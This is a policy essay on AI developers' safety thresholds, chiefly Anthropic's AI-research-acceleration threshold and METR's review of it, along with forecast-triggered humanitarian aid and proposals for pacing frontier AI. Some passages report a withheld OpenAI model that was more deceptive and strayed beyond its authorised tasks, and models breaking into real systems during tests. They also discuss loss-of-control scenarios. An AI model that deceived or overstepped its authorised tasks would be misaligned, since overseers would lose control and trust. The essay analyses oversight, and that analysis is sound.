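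A developer that expects to reach the next tier in six months, but needs a year to build the safeguards for it, does not have to start building them or slow down because of that estimate. A separate rule comes closest to requiring action. If a model's risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the developer must deal with them before going ahead. This rule could apply to a developer whose safeguards were going to be late, but it concerns a particular model and relies on the developer's own judgment of what is acceptable. The EU's AI Office receives the full framework, so it can compare the estimated dates with the list of safeguards and ask about any gap, but the public may see only a summary.

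Developers' thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research differ in how far they depend on a speed-up that has already happened. OpenAI's 2025 framework counts a model as "Critical" if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI labels this a lagging indicator and also lists a leading one, an AI agent that is better than any human researcher. Anthropic's threshold can be met by a speed-up that is expected but has not yet happened.

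### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic watches AI research closely because a large acceleration in it could make every other danger arrive sooner. Its threshold can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", in which Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has sustained without such help. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

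Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, better methods and more computing power each improve models threefold in an ordinary year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic changed this threshold several times as its models approached it. In 2025 it used a lower one, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it published the rewritten policy. In April it clarified that doubling referred to progress in AI, not to researchers' productivity. In July it added that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic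 says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has "proven difficult to operationalize". That is believable, since the concept is new and hard to measure, but a company that keeps redefining a limit as it gets closer gives outsiders a reason to want someone else to set the limit.

### What METR found

Anthropic let METR, the group that tests AI models, examine its internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80%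 of the acceleration to AI. Different ways of analysing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

Doubling the old pace does not necessarily meet Anthropic's threshold, which is twice the pace the company would expect without AI. If the old pace is 1, the new one is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. The threshold would then be 2.4, and Anthropic's actual pace would be about 1.7 times the pace without AI. However, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold had already been crossed.

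In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic wrote that the overall factor plausibly did exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold.

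"Less than two" and "1.97" are both accurate, but would lead readers to different conclusions about how soon to prepare. Anthropic had some reason for caution, because it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations also leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. This is a serious concern, because publishing methods for faster AI research would spread the danger that the threshold is meant to limit. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and say where redactions affected them, but the public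 has to trust METR's judgment of how strong the evidence is.

### Meeting a threshold on expectation

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced on 10 November, five days after METR's reports, that it had met the threshold. The announcement came in an amended filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic based it on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are consistent because the earlier one was only about that model, while the announcement was about where the research was heading.

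Zinner also compared three versions of the filing. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. That gives the company good reason to act on a forecast of the next acceleration rather than wait for test results, which describe research that is already finished.

The policy sets out what Anthropic will do at this threshold:

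- run ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers
- keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models
- test the character and behaviour of its models systematically
- get better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- report on all of this, with at least one independent expert reviewing the report.

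Anthropic had started some of this work, the security research projects, by 2 April. Expecting to reach a threshold should encourage this kind of early start. But the policy sets no deadline for finishing the list, and on 10 November the company was still "evaluating the implications". Risk reports are due every three to six months, so the one after August's should appear by February 2027.

Anthropic did not have to slow down, because its promise to delay applies only if it is clearly ahead or if every competitor has strong safeguards. The best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of test results in November, so a clear lead would be hard to show. It would be equally hard to show that every competitor has strong safeguards, given how many of them had models break into real systems during tests that summer. It is also uncertain whether a threshold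 met on expectation makes any existing model "highly capable" in the policy's sense.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group chaired by the physicist Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. Anthropic deserves some credit for an announcement that could have worried investors just before it went public. But declaring the threshold early demanded fairly little of the company, because it led mainly to security work and reporting. A company would find it much harder to make the same forecast if doing so meant it had to stop training.

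Outsiders know least about the basis for the forecast. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it kept METR from describing its forecasts for future models. The forecast is therefore not yet specific enough for outsiders to check later whether it was right.

### Models held back in 2026

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

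This is the best evidence in the record that a company's tests can stop a product, since OpenAI gave up a release in a close race. It is weaker evidence for if-then commitments, because OpenAI had not published the standard or said beforehand what score would block a release. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the result alone decided the outcome or executives weighed it against other things. The decision also came in the same weeks as OpenAI's pause in training, when another failure would have been especially embarrassing. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

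The American government acted against models with even less prior agreement on what would trigger action. A presidential order in June 2026 called for companies to voluntarily give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it ruled out any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

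The withdrawal shows that a government can quickly take a leading model off the market. No safety framework guarantees such a withdrawal. But without a published threshold, a developer could not have prepared for the order, and outsiders cannot tell whether the 19 days made anyone safer. Other companies also learned little about what to avoid. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing arrangements.

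### What the state laws enforce

Three American states have passed laws that make parts of the safety frameworks compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, protect whistleblowers, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

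These laws mostly require companies to disclose their plans and follow them. California can fine a developer that ignores its framework, but the developer writes the framework itself and can change its promises as long as it publishes the new version with a justification. Punishing broken promises also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the promises modest. Anthropic's policy is voluntary, and the company addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents, so a regulator may have no power to enforce the policy's more ambitious plans.

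Audits should help, because an outsider will be able to check whether a company ran the tests it described. Few governments could do this themselves. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that most were weaker at testing AI and verifying compliance than at setting up institutions. It recommends setting capability thresholds before release when the consequences may be hard to reverse. None of the three states has done this.

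### Proposals to slow the frontier

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for the industry to improve its models more slowly, though he opposes a general pause. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

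The 90-day wait would delay a company's next model by less than 90 days, because its staff could keep working with the older model. If the new model would double the speed of research, the staff would do in 90 days what they could have done in 45 with the new model, so the delay would be 45 days. The delay would be about eight days if the new model increased the speed by only 10%, and 60 days if it tripled the speed. The rule therefore slows companies most when AI is accelerating research most, without anyone having to measure the acceleration first.

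Whether 60 to 90 days is long enough depends on the safeguard. Anthropic rebuilt the protections around its hacking tests in under six weeks, but the laboratory trial with beginners took more than a year. The proposal would also need to define a "much stronger" model, or companies could release many small improvements and never have to wait.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and move each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested measuring AI's strength by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity generally goes with greater ability. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4. At 50%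 its perplexity is 2, and perfect prediction would bring it to 1.

Perplexity has practical advantages as a trigger. A company can measure it before turning a model into a product, and for years it fell predictably as companies used more computing power. The trend is less dependable now. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's data that a closely related measure had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. At that rate, a company would reach a limit it had expected to reach in seven years in about one.

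Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would lead them to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. The third objection is the most serious, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous, and possibly harder to control. The first two objections are reasons to add other tests more than to abandon this one. Gaming would be harder if an independent body chose the text and kept it secret.

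Amodei's proposal includes a consequence and a government to enforce it, but does not define the models it covers. OpenAI's has a number that a company can check, but does not say which safeguards would be adequate or who would judge them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Leading developers could gain from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, but a wait that applies only to much stronger models would mainly delay the leaders.

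Both companies can begin without waiting for a law. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing that the company would bring in the evaluators on its own and adopt the rest only if the whole industry did.

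## Making a forecast trigger action

The proposals from Amodei and OpenAI would restrain AI companies once their models reach a certain level. Humanitarian agencies have gone further by releasing money on the basis of a forecast, before the harm arrives.

### Cash before a flood

*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of forecast-based aid: a forecast threshold, a plan of action agreed in advance, and money already set aside. The United Nations tried it along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in July 2020, with two thresholds. The first was a better than even chance, forecast ten days ahead, of a flow that the river reaches about once in five years. When the forecast crossed it on 4 July, the World Food Programme began phoning households to check their details. The second was a water level 0.85 metres above the official danger mark, forecast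 five days ahead. The forecast crossed that threshold on 11 July, and three days later the agency started sending each of 23,434 poor households enough cash for about two weeks' food.

Households received the money an average of seven days before the water peaked in their area. In the previous year's flood, cash from the same UN fund had arrived 100 days after the peak.

The agency paid through a single mobile money company, so households without a working account there were not paid. Pople and colleagues compared 2,235 of these households with 6,803 that were paid. About 59% of the paid households had done something to prepare for the flood, such as moving their animals, compared with 53% of the unpaid households. Ten to twelve weeks after the payments, children had eaten three meals the day before in 84% of paid households and 80% of unpaid ones. In a smaller survey five months after the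 flood, 29% of unpaid households recalled an adult going a whole day without food during it, and the rate among paid households was 62% lower. The paid households were slightly better educated, which may explain a little of the difference. The study compared cash with no cash, so it cannot show that early cash is better than late cash.

*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive the same sum of money either within days of the flood's peak or at least a month after it. Before the later groups were paid, the early group scored 2.4% higher on a measure of diet and reported less depression. The difference disappeared once both groups had the money, so the early group was better off for several weeks and no worse off afterwards. However, the researchers chose all the recipients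 before the flood, so the trial does not measure the cost of paying people whom the flood then misses.

The benefits can last longer when the money pays for something that would be impossible later. Anticipation Hub's *Acting early, but to what end?*, a review of evaluations in six countries, describes Mongolian herders who received $236 and veterinary kits before an extreme winter and avoided large losses of livestock. Many AI safeguards also need funding in advance, because nobody can build them in the week they are needed.

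### Famine warnings and pandemic bonds

In Somalia in 2011, funding came late despite good forecasts. According to FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012), the American-funded famine warning network and its UN counterpart had issued warnings for 11 months before the UN declared a famine in July, including a specific warning of famine in March. Significant funding arrived only in July, according to Circle of Blue. The famine probably killed about 258,000 people, half of them children under five (IPS's *Another Somalian Famine* (2017)).

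By the five questions, this was a failure of response. *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012) argues that earlier aid could have protected people's livelihoods before they became destitute. Southern Somalia was at war, so earlier aid would not have reached everyone. But donors had four months between the specific warning and the famine declaration, and no rule required them to act in that time.

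The World Bank's pandemic bonds did come with a rule for when to pay out. After the 2014 Ebola outbreak, the bank set up a fund to help the poorest countries during epidemics. Part of it was insurance, backed by investors who bought $320 million in bonds and would lose that money if an outbreak met certain conditions. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus, which included that at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began, 250 people had died in eligible countries, and cases there were growing exponentially.

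An independent company reported on 17 April 2020 that Covid-19 had met every condition for a payout, more than a month after the World Health Organization called it a pandemic. The fund then paid $195.84 million to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. The last of the money arrived by 30 September, five and a half months after the company's report.

The bank points out that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the insurance paid out. Meenan replies in *The future of pandemic financing* that those cases came from 59 countries, so a severe crisis was evident much earlier. He blames much of the delay on the growth condition, which was so complicated that slightly different case numbers might have prevented any payment. The bonds had the money and the binding rule that Somalia lacked, but the rule required deaths before any payout, and countries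 could not spend the money on preparing for an outbreak.

### When to start building a safeguard

A flood agency can send cash within days, but an AI safeguard may take months to build, so a trigger for building one should specify both a probability and a lead time.

The probability comes from the break-even rule in the first section, C ÷ (L × r), which gave 2.5% for a $100 million safeguard that would prevent 40% of a $10 billion harm. Forecasters usually estimate when AI will gain an ability, however, and a new ability does not always lead to harm. If h is the chance that it does, the threshold for the ability is

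C ÷ (h × L × r).

Suppose the ability is a freely downloadable model's capacity to shut down a power grid without expert help, and there is a one-in-four chance that somebody uses it to do $10 billion of damage. The threshold is then $100 million ÷ (0.25 × $10 billion × 0.4), or 10%.

The earliest plausible arrival is the date by which the ability has a 10% forecast chance of having arrived. Work on a safeguard should start when this date is nearer than the safeguard's lead time. Equivalently, an agency can start when the forecast chance of the ability arriving within the lead time passes 10%.

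Suppose forecasters give the grid-attacking model a 10% chance of arriving within 8 months and a 50% chance within 18, and the safeguard takes 9 months to build. The agency should start today, and is already about a month late, because the safeguard would not be ready until a month after the chance reaches 10%. The table compares this plan with two more familiar ones, assuming the chance rises evenly between the forecast dates.

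| When work starts | When the safeguard is ready | Chance that the ability arrives first | Average time unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Month 9 | 14% | 0.5 months |
| Month 9, to be ready by the median date | Month 18 | 50% | 3.4 months |
| When tests show that the ability exists | 9 months after it arrives | 100% | 9 months |

A plan timed to the forecast's median date has a 50% chance of being late, although it seems to meet the forecast exactly. Waiting for a test result before acting guarantees nine months without protection unless somebody can block the model's release.

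Starting early also means the agency spends money sooner and may have to redo work when it learns more. If each unprotected month meant $20 million in preventable harm, starting now instead of in month 9 would prevent about $58 million of that harm on average. Starting now is worthwhile if the extra spending and wasted work cost less than that.

The agency could reduce the waste by using two thresholds, as in Bangladesh. It could release a small sum for designs, contracts and staff once the probability reached a low threshold, and the rest at a higher one. If $5 million of this work last year had cut the remaining lead time to five months, the agency could wait another three months before committing the rest.

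### What the commitment has to name

A forecast that crosses a threshold will not prompt anyone to act unless the response is decided beforehand. The table sets out such a commitment for the power-grid example.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The question | Within nine months, will anyone be able to download a model that passes a named test of attacks on grid equipment? |
| The forecasters | A panel of 20, mixing AI experts with people who have good forecasting records, none of them employed by the agency or an AI company |
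| The threshold | A median forecast of 10% or more in any month |
| The action | Begin isolating and monitoring the equipment on an agreed list |
| The money | $100 million in an account that opens when the panel's forecast reaches the threshold |
| The person bound | A named official, who has to start within seven days |
| The rule for standing down | Stop if the median stays below 5% for three months, and review the whole commitment every year |

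The question should be simple enough for anyone to check the answer. Meenan advises designers of disaster insurance to start with a simple trigger and add complexity later, since each extra condition is another way for the trigger to fail. The threshold for stopping work is lower than the threshold for starting it, so that a forecast moving between 9% and 11% does not halt the work every other month.

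AI companies' current commitments lack several of these parts. Even the forecasts called for in the EU's code of practice do not set a start date for any safeguard.

### Poor forecasts, interested parties and broken promises

Forecasters' record on AI is a serious objection to tying action to forecasts. In 2022 neither superforecasters nor experts gave AI as much as a 10% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, so a plan set to act at 10% would not have been triggered by either group's forecast. The Jamuna forecasts were far more reliable because they drew on decades of investment in measuring rivers.

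Ignoring forecasts does not avoid the problem, though, because an agency that waits is acting as if the ability won't arrive within the lead time. It is better to adjust the threshold to the forecasters' record. If events they give a 5% chance happen 10% of the time, an agency that wants to act at a 10% chance should set the trigger at 5%. The commitment should also take effect if a test finds the ability before the forecast reaches the threshold. The response would still be late, but it would limit the damage from a complete surprise.

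A second worry is manipulation. A company that would have to pay for a safeguard wants a low forecast, and one that sells safeguards wants a high one. Using the median helps. If a panel of 20 had an average forecast of 10.4%, one member changing her answer from 12% to zero would lower the average to 9.8%, below the threshold, but would hardly move the median. The median doesn't help if the company chooses the panel or withholds evidence the panel needs. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) suggests an independent panel with rotating membership for a similar purpose. Its members would also need confidential access to companies' test results, and somebody would have to check that the results were complete.

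False alarms are unavoidable with a low threshold. If forecasters are accurate, nine in ten of the abilities they give a 10% chance of arriving within nine months won't arrive by then. Often the ability will arrive later, so the safeguard will only be early, but sometimes it won't arrive at all. In Mozambique, the charity GiveDirectly sent $225 each to 4,183 people, about $940,000 in total, because of a flood forecast, but severe floods never came to their villages. The money still helped the people who received it. Better security for a power grid would also be useful after a false alarm, because it keeps out human attackers too. A filter that blocks legitimate biologists has no such benefit, so it needs a higher threshold or an easier way to switch it off.

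The hardest problem is that organisations can rewrite their promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause. Investors in the pandemic bonds could not, because they had handed over their money at the start under a binding contract. Mengesha proposes that AI companies put up bonds or insurance that they would forfeit if they failed to act on their own triggers. These would have to be large. If keeping a promise would cost a company $60 million in lost sales, and outsiders would detect only half of all breaches, the company would be better off breaking the promise unless the bond were at least $120 million. A cheaper addition would be to require notice before a company weakens a commitment. If the notice period were as long as the safeguard's lead time, others would have time to build a substitute.

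### Preparing for many scenarios

Another approach does not require forecasting which danger will come first. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) starts from what a government must be able to do in a crisis. The paper notes that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread.

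In the first of three steps, they collect 28 scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. To vary them, they choose three features for each group, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for scenarios with every combination of those features.

Second, raters assess possible government actions, such as containing a model that companies have already deployed, against each scenario. They judge whether each action applies, whether a competent government could carry it out without preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from one to three.

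The last step is to choose a decision rule. A cautious government might count the scenarios in which an action helps without serious side effects, while a government worried mainly about extinction might count only the worst scenarios.

In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 possible actions. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule, so a government could start with these before deciding how much risk to accept. The exception was a rule that counted only actions able to stop a crisis, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing deployed models in 32%. Governments would generally have to prepare 12 of the 13 actions in advance, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 at once.

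These results are tentative because no action had more than two raters, all from the research team. Coordination also applies to nearly any crisis, so a method that rewards breadth will tend to rank it highly. Still, the team's two cheapest recommendations do not depend on the scores. They are to name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and to check that officials already have working contacts at AI companies and allied regulators.

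Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not include triggers, so a government can use it to decide which abilities to build but not when to pay for the expensive ones. The method works best alongside a forecast trigger, which would set the start date for actions too costly to keep ready all the time.

### Exchanging plans

Organisations also need to know what others will do. In his own paper, Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their if-then plans. A public authority would give them all the same scenarios, and each would state what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had committed. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts and test the plans in exercises. Companies with good plans could get lighter regulation or access to public computing power.

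Mengesha bases part of his argument on experiments on climate cooperation. When players did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay, they stopped contributing enough to stay below it, even though they all wanted to avoid crossing it. He attributes this to doubt about what the other players would do, which a shared record of plans could reduce.

The Tumbler Ridge case shows what a registry might reveal. If OpenAI had filed its rule for calling the police, the RCMP could have seen before the attack that the company would not report a threat that was credible but not imminent, though the police might not have objected.

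Nobody has tried the registry, and Mengesha lists several ways it could fail. Companies could file impressive plans that they are unable or unwilling to carry out, or lobby to keep awkward scenarios out of the library. Some plans would also be useful to attackers or competitors, so he would restrict who can read them. He considers a global system unrealistic for now and would start within one country or between two allies. A small registry would cost little, and even an unenforceable plan would give investigators a dated record to compare with what the company later did.

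### An early-warning body for AI

Several people have called for a body to collect the warning signs. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a December 2025 meeting at which 36 experts found that AI incidents come to light mainly through journalists, social media and lawsuits. After the Hugging Face break-in, CNAS (2026), an American think tank, urged the government to get more information from companies and expand its ability to evaluate new risks. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) discuss "indications and warning", the intelligence practice of deciding beforehand which signs to watch for.

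*Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an Oman Observer article by a former head of the American cybersecurity agency, sets out the most detailed plan. Technical leaders from AI companies would meet intelligence and security officials every week to examine incidents, near misses and new abilities. They would write a classified assessment of the most dangerous plausible explanation and what to do about it. The assessment would go to a single White House official with the authority to order more tests or convene an emergency response. According to the article, this would need no new agency or law.

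If OpenAI had reported its May 2026 findings, such a council could have connected them with similar behaviour at other companies. But Somalia had a capable early-warning body, and the money still did not arrive in time despite its warnings. The Future Society similarly cautions that, without enforcement, reporting rules document incidents faster but do not prevent them.

Naming one accountable official improves on a discussion group. The plan still sets no threshold and reserves no money, so the official could receive 52 assessments a year and find a reason to postpone a decision each time. The council would have more effect if it also ran the forecasts that trigger a few funded commitments. Work would then already be under way, and the official would need a reason to stop it.
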